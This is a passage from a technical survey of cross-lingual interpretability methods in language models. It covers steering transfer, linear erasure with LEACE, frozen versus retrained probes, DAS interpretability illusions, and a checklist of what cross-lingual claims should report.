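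*Double Trouble* found that adding a second training language shifted English concepts, which suggests that other languages also influence English. The shift was larger than the differences between English-only models trained from different random starting points, even when the amount of English was the same. On average it peaked in the middle layers, where the logit lens had suggested an English space in Llama 2. The study did not steer the models, and half of the bilingual training was in the second language, far more than in Llama 2. Still, even if a bilingual model's middle layers are closest to English, they differ from those of a model trained only on English.

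### An experiment to separate the explanations

No published study appears to have repeated the steering comparison in a model trained mostly on a language other than English. Llama 2 7B and Baichuan 2 7B would be a practical pair for doing so. Both have 32 layers, and *Brain-LLM Alignment Tracks Training Data, Not Typology* (2026) uses them as an approximate match that differs mainly in training languages, with about 90 per cent English for Llama 2 and 55 per cent Chinese for Baichuan 2.

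A researcher could take topic vectors from English and Chinese sentences, scale them to equal length, and use them to steer both models in third languages such as Spanish and Japanese. Repeating this with 100 sentences per topic instead of ten would reduce random error. If noise had produced an advantage of 25 per cent, the largest possible, the larger sample would reduce it to about 3 per cent.

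| Explanation | Llama 2 | Baichuan 2 | With 100 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral space, equally good vectors | No gap | No gap | No gap |
| Space centred on the dominant language | English vectors work better | Chinese vectors work better | Gap remains |
| Less noise in the dominant language | English vectors work better | Chinese vectors work better | Gap nearly disappears |
| Better example sentences in English | English vectors work better | English vectors work better | Gap remains |

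Spanish may respond better to English, and Japanese to Chinese, in any model, so how much the gap changes from one model to the other matters more than its size in either. Two public models also differ in vocabulary and in the quality of their training text. Training matched models from scratch, as *Double Trouble* did, would remove those differences, but the test would work only if models of that size can be steered reliably.

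A second test could use no English vectors. Chinese and Hungarian have separate words for an older brother (哥哥, *báty*) and a younger one (弟弟, *öcs*), while English normally uses *brother* for both. The researcher would compute the difference between the model's vectors for the two Chinese words in context and add it to the model's activations on a Hungarian prompt about a brother. If the model's middle layers keep only what the English word expresses, the added vector should barely affect the choice between *báty* and *öcs*. Because English can also express the distinction with a phrase such as "older brother", successful transfer would rule out only a pivot through single English words. The researcher should also test a Hungarian vector, because a model with weak Hungarian might fail even if its shared space is neutral.

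## What failed and one-sided transfers show

Suppose a researcher finds a direction for grammatical number in English, edits Spanish activations along it, and the Spanish verbs stay the same. The model may represent number separately in the two languages, but the result has five other possible causes, and each requires a different test.

### Why an edit may do nothing

The English direction may be a poor estimate. The simplest check is to test it on English sentences. If it works there, the researcher can estimate it again from new sentences or from several languages together. *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) took the second approach in three models and 11 languages. On English text, the success rates of a direction estimated from English words alone and one estimated from many languages differed by no more than a point. Pooling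 mattered most for languages with moderate or little training text. When an English direction fails in such a language, a usable shared direction may still exist.

Steering results also depend on how the direction is estimated. In *CLaS-Bench*, steering towards Arabic with a probe's direction scored only 14.5, but probe directions did much worse overall than differences in means. A failure with a probe's direction is therefore weak evidence that the model has no usable direction.

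A transfer may also fail because the edit was made at the wrong layer or strength. When Srivastav steered a 24-layer Qwen model from English to Chinese, the edit worked best from layer 17 onwards and was weaker around layer 12. From English to Spanish, it worked at layers 5 to 7 and again at 17 to 21. Erasing the language direction while the model wrote Chinese had almost no effect in the early and middle layers, but at the last layer it cut the share of Chinese characters from 89 to 18 per cent.

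Steering strength made as much difference. Without steering, the model answered 92 per cent of 200 school science questions correctly. Moderate steering made it reason in Chinese on 98 per cent of them, and it still got 80.5 per cent right. Under strong steering it always wrote Chinese but never gave a valid answer. Before accepting a null result, researchers therefore need to test a range of layers and strengths, using both the target language's own direction and the borrowed one.

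The property may also be decodable but unused, as the subject noun's number is in BERT's last layers. In that case, erasing or swapping the Spanish direction shouldn't change the verb either, even though some other edit at the same layer does. Without that other edit, the researcher can't tell an unused property from a broken experiment.

The model may use the shared direction but also keep a copy of the same information in directions private to Spanish. Such copies can explain why gender erasure failed to transfer between languages in mBERT. The test proposed for French pronouns, which erases the shared and private directions separately and then together, applies here too.

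The researcher can conclude that the property is not shared only after ruling out these causes and confirming that the output had room to change. The English direction must work in English, and the Spanish direction in Spanish, while the English direction fails in Spanish at every reasonable layer and strength. The sample must also be large enough to detect a moderate effect, since a change of 2 points with a margin of error of 10 is too imprecise to count as a null result. Even then, the conclusion covers only linear directions at the positions tested.

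### Room to change

An edit can't improve a task much if the model already does it almost perfectly. One correction is to divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

$$H = \frac{\text{after} - \text{before}}{1 - \text{before}}$$

In an invented example, an edit raises accuracy from 90 to 95 per cent in German and from 20 to 40 per cent in Swahili. The gain in Swahili is four times as large in points, but $H$ is 0.5 for German (5 of a possible 10 points) and 0.25 for Swahili (20 of a possible 80). An erasure should lower accuracy, so the equivalent measure is the fall divided by the difference between the original accuracy and chance.

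The correction is unreliable when accuracy before the edit is already close to 100 per cent. With 100 test questions, one more correct answer raises $H$ by 0.1 in German but by about 0.01 in Swahili. The correction also assumes that a perfect edit would bring accuracy to 100 per cent, which may be false if some questions are ambiguous.

A small gain is not always due to a lack of room for improvement. In *Discovering Low-rank Subspaces for Language-agnostic Multilingual Representations*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2024) removed language information from *embeddings*, single vectors that each represent a whole text. They then searched for each sentence's translation by taking the nearest vector in the other language. Accuracy over 36 languages rose from 57.7 to 65.1 per cent in XLM-R, but only from 95.47 to 95.54 per cent in LaBSE, an encoder trained on translations. $H$ is 0.17 for XLM-R and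 0.015 for LaBSE, so the edit did much less for LaBSE even in proportion to the room available. Xie and colleagues suggest that LaBSE's training had already aligned the languages, which would leave the edit little to correct.

### Two erasures of language identity

A null result is more informative when another edit shows that the output could have changed. *Where Do Multilingual Vision-Language Encoders Fail on Low-Resource Languages?* includes such a comparison for two encoders that map images and captions into one space, where an image should lie closest to its own caption. A linear classifier could identify a caption's language with over 99 per cent accuracy. Erasing language information with LEACE reduced this accuracy to chance, but changed the share of images matched to the right caption by at most 1.5 percentage points. In one of the encoders, MetaCLIP-2, the average share for five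 low-resource languages fell from 44.1 to 43.0 per cent, while removing 12 random directions lowered it to 43.6.

MetaCLIP-2 matched only 22.1 per cent of images to their Swahili captions. The researchers ran the same captions in English and copied the activation at the end of each into the Swahili run, three layers before the output. This raised the figure to 69.1 per cent, and French captions raised it to 78.7 per cent. Activations from unrelated English captions made matching much worse, so the content of the caption mattered. The patch in effect gives the model a translation, so it can't show what is wrong with the Swahili captions, but it shows that the erasure had room to help.

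Erasing language helped greatly in a different setting. Fan, Sachan and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium Is Not the Message*, applied LEACE to embeddings of Swiss court summaries. The task was to match a German or Italian summary to the summary of the same case in the other language, searching a collection that contained both languages. With the embedding model E5-large, the right summary ranked first 17.5 per cent of the time before erasure and 82.6 per cent afterwards.

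The most likely reason for the difference is which texts are ranked against each other. Suppose similarity is a content score plus a bonus of 0.4 when two texts are in the same language. For a German query, the right Italian summary scores 0.8 on content, and the wrong summaries score 0.5.

| Collection searched | Right Italian summary | Best wrong summary | Effect of erasing language |
|---|---|---|---|
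| Italian only | 0.8 | 0.5 (Italian) | None, because the right summary is already first |
| German and Italian | 0.8 | 0.9 (German) | The right summary moves from second to first |

The vision-language study scored each language separately, so a caption never competed with captions in other languages. Any constant that a language adds to the similarity is therefore the same for every candidate and can't affect their order. Erasing it may have no effect even if the encoder would strongly favour some languages in a mixed collection.

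Roy, Constant and colleagues (2020), in *LAReQA*, called the two situations *weak alignment* and *strong alignment*. Under weak alignment, the nearest text in another language is the most relevant one in that language. Strong alignment also requires relevant texts in other languages to be closer than irrelevant texts in the same language, which can only be tested on a collection that mixes languages.

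Xie and colleagues tested mBERT on both kinds of collection. The single-language column shows the percentage of translations found. The mixed column shows mean average precision for a version of mBERT trained to match questions with answers. This score is 100 if every correct answer ranks above every wrong one.

| Edit | Single-language collection | Mixed collection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.5 | 23.4 |
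| Subtract each language's mean | 39.6 | 44.7 |
| Project out a language subspace | 44.6 | 45.9 |

The method in the middle row comes closest to removing a constant, and as expected, it helps much more in the mixed collection. Projecting out the whole subspace also helps in the single-language collection. The subspace contains information about syntax that varies between sentences, so removing it can reorder candidates in the same language. The comparison between columns is not exact because their tasks and models differ.

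*LANGSAE EDITING* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence by counting wrong results. When the researchers searched a ten-language collection with Chinese queries, an average of 17.0 of the first 20 results were irrelevant Chinese texts. After they switched off the sparse autoencoder features associated with each text's language, this fell to 5.3, and ranking quality rose from 0.34 to 0.69 on a scale from 0 to 1. Passing the embeddings through the autoencoder without switching anything off gave a ranking quality of 0.35, so reconstruction alone doesn't explain the gain. Ranking quality for Russian queries hardly improved, from 0.274 to 0.277.

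The kind of collection is probably not the only difference. Fan and colleagues found that erasure helped more when a single direction accounted for more of the variation in the embeddings (correlation 0.79). When they used erasure when searching for translations within one target language, results barely changed on most of the 28 tasks but improved considerably on a few. They also cite an earlier study in which LEACE had mixed results in multilingual search. In the vision-language encoders, captions in some low-resource languages lie unusually close together, and removing what they have in common may not make them easier to tell apart. The researchers also tried and failed to erase a nonlinear trace of language, so such a trace could still be causing the damage.

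Repeating the vision-language experiment with captions in all 11 languages as candidates would help explain its null result. If erasing language information then improved matching, the original result would mean only that this information had no effect on matching when all the candidates were in one language.

### The same subspace with different meanings

In mBERT, reading gender transferred between languages, but erasing it mostly did not. Riemenschneider and Frank (2026), in *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry*, found the opposite pattern in small one-layer transformers. They trained each model on two invented languages with no symbols in common. Both languages described addition on a clock with 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112, so that 100 + 20 makes 7. Each model always answered a sum in the language it was given in. For each set of tasks, the researchers analysed 20 models that were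 at least 98 per cent accurate on sums left out of training.

They averaged the final activations for each of the 113 answers and defined each language's answer subspace as the eight main directions along which these averages vary. In models trained only on addition, the subspaces had an overlap of 0.944 between languages, where 1 means identical and random subspaces score 0.211. Erasing one language's subspace lowered accuracy in the other by 98.9 points. Erasing a subspace taken from a separately trained model lowered it by 0.1 points.

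However, the same direction did not stand for the same number in both languages. When the researchers gave the model a sum in one language and read the answer with the other language's output vectors, the answer was right 1.1 per cent of the time, against 0.9 per cent by chance.

Addition alone does not determine which number each symbol stands for. Doubling every number turns 3 + 4 = 7 into 6 + 8 = 14, which is also correct. Counting other multipliers and shifts around the clock, there are 12,656 ways to relabel the numbers and keep every sum correct. A trained model need not follow one of these relabellings exactly. But the two languages never appear together in training, so the task does not reward aligning them, for example by giving their symbols for 7 the same direction.

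Erasure still transfers because it removes the whole subspace, however the numbers are arranged inside it. Let the columns of $B$ be perpendicular directions of length 1 that span one language's answer subspace, and let $\mu$ be the mean activation of the language under test. The edit is

$$h' = h - BB^{\top}(h-\mu)$$

If the other language uses the same subspace with its directions rotated by $R$, its own matrix is $BR$. But

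$$(BR)(BR)^{\top} = BRR^{\top}B^{\top} = BB^{\top}$$

so both languages' matrices give exactly the same edit. Reading a number across languages is different, because the direction for 7 in one language has to match the direction for 7 in the other.

Adding a second task could resolve the ambiguity. In one version, the models also learned to give the larger of two numbers. With that task, doubling no longer works because it turns 60 into 7 and 10 into 20, which reverses their order.

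| Tasks | Subspace overlap | Accuracy lost after the other language's erasure | Cosine between matching numbers | Numbers read correctly across languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.944 | 98.9 points | 0.015 | 1.1% |
| Addition, twice | 0.928 | 98.5 points | 0.003 | 1.2% |
| Addition and subtraction | 0.855 | 93.5 points | 0.039 | 1.2% |
| Addition and larger number | 0.924 | 97.9 points | 0.843 | 12.5% |

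A second copy of addition made no difference, so the alignment of the numbers did not come from the extra training. Subtraction aligned only zero. The equation $a - a = 0$ remains true when every number is multiplied by the same factor, but only if zero stays fixed. In models trained on subtraction alone, reading across languages was correct 77.5 per cent of the time for zero and 1.1 per cent for other numbers.

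Even in models also trained on the larger-number task, reading numbers across languages succeeded only 12.5 per cent of the time. The directions for matching numbers were similar, but not similar enough to tell 113 numbers apart. An easier test, recognising sums equal to 1, transferred better. A classifier trained in one language was 77 per cent accurate in the other, but at chance in models trained only on addition.

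Chang and colleagues' results on XLM-R left open whether two languages could fill the same subspace while its directions meant different things in each. Riemenschneider and Frank show that this can happen in a trained model. It probably happens less in models trained on real text, because names, numerals and translations connect their languages. The risk of a mismatch also depends on the property. Singular and plural differ along one line, so the only possible mismatch is a reversal, in which a push towards the plural produces the singular. A property with many values, such as grammatical case, can be mismatched in many more ways. For such properties, successful erasure shows that two languages depend on the same subspace, but a swap is needed to show that they use it in the same way.

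### When transfer works only one way

Transfer can be one-sided even when both languages have had identical training. In nine of the 20 models trained only on subtraction, zero could be read from one language to the other but not in reverse. The order in which the model had learned the languages did not explain this pattern. In the direction that failed, the model gave the same wrong number for an average of 95 per cent of equations of the form $a - a$.

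The two directions are separate tests. Reading from language A to language B compares A's activations with B's output vectors, and reading from B to A compares B's activations with A's output vectors, so one pair can match when the other does not.

A simpler reason steering can be one-sided is that the two languages' steering vectors can differ in length. Suppose English and Spanish use the same coordinate for number, and the model writes a plural verb whenever that coordinate is above zero. English singulars are at −3 and plurals at 3, while Spanish singulars are at −1 and plurals at 1, so the difference-in-means vectors have lengths 6 and 2. Adding the English vector moves a Spanish singular to 5, which makes the verb plural, but adding the Spanish vector moves an English singular only to −1, which leaves the verb singular.

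| Edit | New value | Verb |
|---|---|---|
| Add the English vector to a Spanish singular | −1 + 6 = 5 | Plural |
| Add the Spanish vector to an English singular | −3 + 2 = −1 | Singular |

The mechanism is identical, but only the English vector transfers. Doubling the Spanish vector would make it work in English too.

A default language can have a similar effect. Srivastav pushed models towards and away from English along the same direction, reversing only its sign. In Qwen 3.5-9B, 82.5 per cent of outputs switched from Chinese to English without becoming repetitive, compared with 6.6 per cent from English to Chinese. English was the easier target in all eight combinations of model and language pair that included it. Lasnier and colleagues found that their models could still write English after losing their language heads, and they attribute this to a strong English default that other languages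 have to override.

With several languages, researchers can separate these influences. Liu and colleagues distinguish a language's average effect as a source from its average response as a target. This suggests writing the effect of A's vector in B as

$$E_{A \to B} = m + s_A + t_B + r_{AB}$$

where $m$ is the overall average, $s_A$ measures how good a source A is, $t_B$ measures how responsive B is, and $r_{AB}$ is whatever is particular to the pair. The asymmetry between two languages is then

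$$E_{A \to B} - E_{B \to A} = (s_A - t_A) - (s_B - t_B) + (r_{AB} - r_{BA})$$

The difference between the two directions of transfer can be large even if both pair terms are zero. For example, evil persona vectors were found to transfer better from high-resource to low-resource languages, but this might be only because high-resource languages give cleaner vectors. If a model used separate mechanisms for two languages, the pair terms should be low in both directions.

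A well-controlled transfer from language A to language B is evidence against complete separation, even if the transfer from B to A fails. If the model did not use A's direction at all when processing B, A's vector should have no more effect there than a random one.

### Permitted conclusions

The table assumes that each success beats a random edit of the same size and that each failure comes from a large enough sample.

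| Pattern of results | Permitted conclusion |
|---|---|
| The source direction fails in its own language | None about sharing, since the estimate or the settings may be bad |
| The target language's own direction fails too | None about sharing, since the settings may be wrong or the property idle there |
| The target's own direction fails under erasure and swapping, but another edit at that layer changes the output | The property is decodable but idle at that layer, for that output |
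| The target language is already near its ceiling or floor | None, until a harder test leaves room to change |
| Both directions work at home, but the source direction fails in the target at every reasonable layer and strength | The target does not make detectable use of the source direction at the positions tested |
| Erasing either the shared or the private part does nothing, but erasing both removes the behaviour | The model has two copies, and either is enough |
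| A probe transfers, but a new probe still succeeds after erasure | The languages share some readable structure, and the target also has private directions; use is undecided |
| Erasure transfers, but direct reading does not | The languages depend on a common subspace but may assign different meanings to its directions |
| Erasing language identity does not affect search within one language | Language information is idle in that comparison; mixed collections remain untested |
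| Transfer works from A to B but not from B to A | B uses something along A's direction; the failure may come from the estimate, the strength, the room to change or a default |

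## When a successful intervention misleads

An edit can change a model's output as predicted, but for a reason unrelated to the prediction. One example involves math problems, which models solve less accurately in Swahili or Telugu than in English. *When Less Language is More* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) suggested that information about the language interferes with the reasoning.

They averaged the activations at the end of the prompt for each of 11 languages, then separated what these averages share from the directions along which they differ. If the columns of $U$ are those directions, the edit is

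$$h' = h - \lambda\,UU^{\top}h$$

and a $\lambda$ of 1 removes the language component completely. Zhao and colleagues weakened this component in the middle layers and restored it in the upper ones, so that the model would still answer in the right language.

Average accuracy on MGSM, which has 250 school mathematics problems in each language, rose by 0.5 to 3.5 points in all ten models. Gains on tests of common sense and general knowledge averaged about 3 points. The share of mathematics answers in the question's language rose or stayed within 0.2 points of its original level. Zhao and colleagues found that stronger edits improved accuracy further but made the models answer in English more often. They conclude that reasoning and language can be separated inside the model.

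### Frozen and retrained probes

Punglia and colleagues first checked whether such an edit removes the information about language. They estimated ten directions per layer from 7,500 translated problems, projected them out completely, and used two kinds of probe to identify the language of an MGSM problem from the edited activations. A *frozen probe* is trained on the original activations, and a *retrained probe* is trained on the edited ones.

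The table shows their accuracy in per cent at one middle layer of each model. Before the edit, the probe's accuracy was 100 per cent, compared with about 9 per cent for guessing.

| Model | Frozen probe | Frozen probe, after removing directions found without language labels | Retrained probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.7 | 36.4 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 24.3 | 18.6 | 100.0 |
| R1-Distill-7B | 94.6 | 99.2 | 100.0 |
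| GLM-Z1-9B | 33.7 | 29.1 | 100.0 |

The retrained probe's accuracy never fell below 99.7 per cent at any layer or setting tested. A researcher who used only the frozen probe would have concluded that the edit had removed most of the language information from three of the four models.

A frozen probe can fail only because the edit has moved the activations relative to the probe's threshold. Suppose English activations lie at $(5,1)$ and French ones at $(1,-1)$. A probe that computes $2h_1 + h_2 - 6$ scores them 5 and −5. Setting the first coordinate to zero changes the scores to −5 and −7, so the probe now classifies both as French. But the second coordinate still separates the two languages, and a new probe trained on the edited activations would use it to tell them apart.

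The third column shows that removing the directions along which activations vary most, found without language labels, disrupted the frozen probe about as much as removing the language directions did. The probe's failure therefore isn't specific to language directions, although removing ten random directions didn't affect the probe.

Partial removal destroys even less. With $\lambda = 0.3$, a value from the range Zhao and colleagues searched, 70 per cent of the component remains, and dividing that component by 0.7 restores the original activation exactly. Their models may have reasoned better with a weaker language signal, but the signal was still present.

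### Correct answers in the wrong language

Punglia and colleagues then tested 37 versions of the edit on Qwen2.5-7B while it solved the MGSM problems. They measured *joint accuracy*, the share of answers that were correct and in the question's language. The table gives percentages for the unedited model, the version with the highest accuracy, and the version with the highest joint accuracy.

| Edit | Correct | In the question's language | Both |
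|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.80 | 99.82 | 62.62 |
| Ten directions, half the reference strength | 65.75 | 80.58 | 53.82 |
| One direction, reference strength | 64.47 | 99.31 | 64.22 |

The ten-direction edit raised accuracy by 3 points, but nearly a fifth of the model's answers were in a different language from the question or in no language the classifier could identify. The edit made the model less useful to someone who asked in Bengali and needed an answer in Bengali.

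Drifting into English may also raise accuracy by letting more answers finish. The experiment cut answers off after 512 tokens, and the same solution usually takes fewer tokens in English. Without any edit, 79 per cent of Telugu answers and 37 per cent of Bengali ones reached the limit. Punglia and colleagues flagged large changes in the number of truncated answers but didn't correct for them.

The one-direction edit raised joint accuracy by 1.6 points, or about 44 of 2,750 answers. Only three of the 37 versions raised joint accuracy, and the researchers chose this one using the same problems they tested it on. They say the result needs to be confirmed on new problems.

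As Punglia and colleagues state, their losses are not grounds for reinterpreting the earlier gains, because the protocols differ. Zhao and colleagues tuned the intervention strength separately for each language, using a score that rewarded both accuracy and the right output language, whereas Punglia and colleagues applied fixed settings to every language.

### The same gain from a different prompt

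If the edit by Zhao and colleagues works by moving the model towards English or Chinese, a prompt that does the same should produce similar gains. Punglia and colleagues left each question in its original language but replaced the eight worked examples and the answer cue with English or Chinese versions. In Qwen2.5-7B, English examples raised accuracy by 1.8 points over nine languages, and Chinese examples raised it by 3.4. The edit raised it by 0.9 points over 11 languages.

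As a side effect, the edit increased the share of answers in the question's language by 4.7 points, whereas English examples lowered it by 65 points and Chinese examples by 95. The prompt experiment therefore shows only that a gain of this size is possible without editing the activations, not that the published edit worked by switching languages. Chinese examples also made Qwen3 slightly less accurate in its reasoning mode.

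Punglia and colleagues also kept the English examples but told GLM-Z1 to answer in the question's language. Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 74.6 per cent, and nearly all answers were in the right language. But joint accuracy rose by 2.1 points in one run and fell by 1.7 in a second, so the apparent improvement may be noise.

### Pathways that are normally inactive

The remaining objections apply to edits in any language. One is that DAS, which searches for whatever direction changes the output as intended, can create a route that the model does not normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed this.

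Their smallest example is a network with three hidden units that copies its input $x$ to its output. The units take the values $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is $2h_2 + h_3$. If $x$ is 1 for a plural subject and −1 for a singular one, the third unit carries grammatical number to the output. The first unit also varies with grammatical number but does not affect the output. The second unit would affect the output if it changed, but it is always zero.

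Replacing the plural activation's component along $(1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$ with the singular value changes the activation from $(1,0,1)$ to $(0,-1,1)$. The output changes from 1 to −1, as if the subject had become singular. The swap takes the difference between the prompts in the first unit and adds half of it to the second, although neither unit normally contributes to the network's output.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model. The model had to complete sentences like "After Ana and Luis arrived, Luis handed the keys to" with the name that appears only once. They used DAS to find one direction inside an MLP that earlier work had found unimportant for this task, and another in the residual stream. The table shows how much a swap reduced the model's preference for the right name. A reduction of more than 100 per cent means that the preference reversed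 on average.

| What they swapped | MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same, without the part that the relevant later weights ignore | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

The residual-stream direction passed all three tests. The MLP direction lost most of its effect when its ignored part was removed, and swapping the whole MLP activation slightly strengthened the right answer. Effective directions could be found even after the MLP's weights were replaced with random ones.

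Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. The MLP swap changed the model's answer only about 4 per cent of the time, which they count as a failure to find any structure. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection, and argue that a component that shifts the preference by half is important because a few such components together would change the answer.

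The reply also argues that the test rejects good directions. In the toy network, removing the part that the output weights map to zero leaves the third unit with only 20 per cent of its effect. But this figure depends on leaving the remainder shorter than length 1. Rescaling it to length 1, as the original code does, restores the full effect, though it would also do so for the misleading direction. Because the network outputs only one number, a swap along the single direction that determines that number always succeeds. The toy example therefore can't show whether the test is sound in a real MLP.

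The two groups agree more on practice. Both value tests on examples held out from the search. Makelov and colleagues also recommend using DAS in the residual stream, where Boguraev and colleagues made their agreement edits.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues, including Boguraev, argue in *Parasite Features* (2026) that a related problem can arise even when the model normally uses the output direction. They consider an absurd rule in which "the man" takes *is* and "the woman" takes *are*. If one direction separates male from female subjects and another controls verb number, a swap along a line between the two can make gender appear to determine number. In experiments on agreement and two-digit addition, DAS found such false features using linear maps slightly more flexible than the usual rotations.

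A misleading intervention can also transfer between languages. Suppose DAS, trained on English, combines an unused direction that separates singular from plural subjects with another that controls the verb. The combined direction will also work in Spanish if Spanish subjects differ along the first and Spanish verbs respond to the second. Success would show that English and Spanish share both directions, but not that the model connects them in either language.

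A difference-in-means direction mostly avoids this problem. In the toy network, the plural and singular means differ by $(2,0,2)$. The second unit does not differ between the two classes, so a swap along that direction leaves it at zero. So when a DAS direction transfers and a difference-in-means direction does not, the extra effect needs an explanation.

### Maps that fit any algorithm

If DAS uses a nonlinear map instead of a rotation, it may find information that no rotation isolates. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map is unrestricted, nearly any network can be made to match any algorithm for the task it solves.

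The proof assumes, among other things, that every input produces a different activation and that some activation produces each possible output. A sufficiently complicated map can then work like a lookup table. It recovers both inputs from their activations, computes the answer the proposed algorithm would give after the swap, and returns an activation that produces that answer.

Their experiments suggest that such maps can also be learned. With a nonlinear map, the results of swaps in a 410-million-parameter model matched a simple algorithm for the two-name task almost perfectly at every stage of training, including before training began. The model started to learn the task only around step 3,000. A successful swap is therefore weak evidence that the model uses the algorithm, unless the map is too simple to perform the task itself.

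The theorem does not cover linear maps, which nearly all the cross-lingual studies use. In the same experiments, the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy. The nonlinear map also failed, as a lookup table would, when Sutter and colleagues trained it on one set of names and tested it on another. A cross-lingual test is even stricter, because a lookup table built from English sentences has no entries for Spanish ones.

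Researchers who use only linear maps could miss variables that a model represents nonlinearly, but it isn't clear how much they would miss. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that nobody had yet found a pretrained large language model that represents a causal variable nonlinearly, although small networks sometimes do.

### Activations the model never produces

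A swap can combine two ordinary activations into an unusual one. Suppose all activations for plural subjects lie within 1 unit of a centre at $(0,0)$. The points $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ are both ordinary, but copying the first coordinate of $(1,0)$ into $(0,1)$ gives $(1,1)$, which is 1.41 units from the centre and outside the normal range. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* proves that this happens for ordinary regions of almost any shape, given enough swaps. It also measures the effect for mean differences, sparse autoencoders and a version of DAS. All three produced activations that differed from natural ones more than natural samples differed from one another.

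Such an activation may be harmless if later layers ignore the unusual part. But it may also trigger a pathway that is inactive on normal text and happens to give the predicted answer, or change some other behaviour that the researcher didn't test. Which of these matters depends on the claim. A steering vector that reliably makes answers shorter is useful however it works, but the same result is weak evidence about how the model normally controls length.

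Cross-lingual edits seem especially prone to this problem, because adding an English vector to a Spanish activation may produce an activation that is unusual in both languages. Large multiples, such as the sixfold activation of "synonym" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, increase the risk. One remedy is to penalise unusual activations during DAS training. In a 7-billion-parameter model, this kept the edited activations closer to natural ones without making the swaps less accurate.

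Researchers can also measure the distance directly. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the models that score answers during training, uses

$$D = \sqrt{(h'-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h'-\mu)}$$

where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of normal activations. By default it flags distances above 2. Without some rescaling, that would flag almost everything, because a perfectly ordinary activation with 768 normally distributed coordinates has a distance of about $\sqrt{768} \approx 28$. For an edit that turns Spanish plurals into singulars, a better threshold would come from real Spanish singulars that the researcher did not use to estimate $\mu$ and $\Sigma$.

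### Interpretable features in untrained models

Sparse autoencoder features often have obvious labels, such as "French text" or "plural noun". *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that automatic interpretability scores for such features do not separate a trained model from one with random weights. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examines whether the autoencoders themselves beat random baselines.

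Text has structure before any model processes it. Even an untrained network receives French and English words as different vectors, so an autoencoder could find a feature that is active only on French. Labeling that feature "French" would be accurate even though the network could not write French.

This objection mostly doesn't apply to experiments that edit a feature and change the output language, since an untrained model can't write fluently in any language. It applies more to counts of features that are active in several languages, because names, numerals and punctuation occur in many languages and would produce some shared features even without training. Repeating the count on an untrained copy of the model would show how many.

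### What a cross-lingual claim should report

Current studies meet some of the resulting requirements much more often than others.

1. The effect of the edit in its source language, and the effect of an edit fitted in the target language. Most studies of agreement and steering report at least one of these, but fewer report both.

2. The effect of a random edit that moves the activations equally far. Recent steering studies often include this. The debiasing studies and the unlearning experiment by Lizzo and Heck lack a comparable control.

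3. Whether each output meets all the conditions at once. If half the answers are correct but in the wrong language, and the other half are wrong but in the right one, both averages are 50 per cent and joint accuracy is zero. Nguyen and colleagues judged each translation on every condition. *CLaS-Bench* combines two averages, and several studies of language switching measured only the language.

4. For a claim that an edit removed something, the accuracy of a retrained probe and the change in the model's output. Studies seldom report both. Gonen and colleagues reported only the first, and the debiasing studies only the second.

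5. For a direction learned from outputs, the score of the same method when trained on an arbitrary rule. Arora and colleagues did this in English, but Boguraev and colleagues did not do it for their cross-lingual swaps.

6. Results on new examples, with the layer and strength chosen on separate data. Testing on new sentences is common, but separate data for choosing the settings is less so. Suppose an edit has no real benefit but changes 25 of 250 answers at random, from right to wrong or the reverse. Accuracy would then typically move by about 2 points, and the best of nine independent settings would appear to gain about 3.

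7. How far the edited activations lie from real ones in the target language that have the intended property. Cross-lingual studies rarely report this. Some measure fluency instead, which can detect broken text but not a fluent answer that the model reached by an abnormal route.
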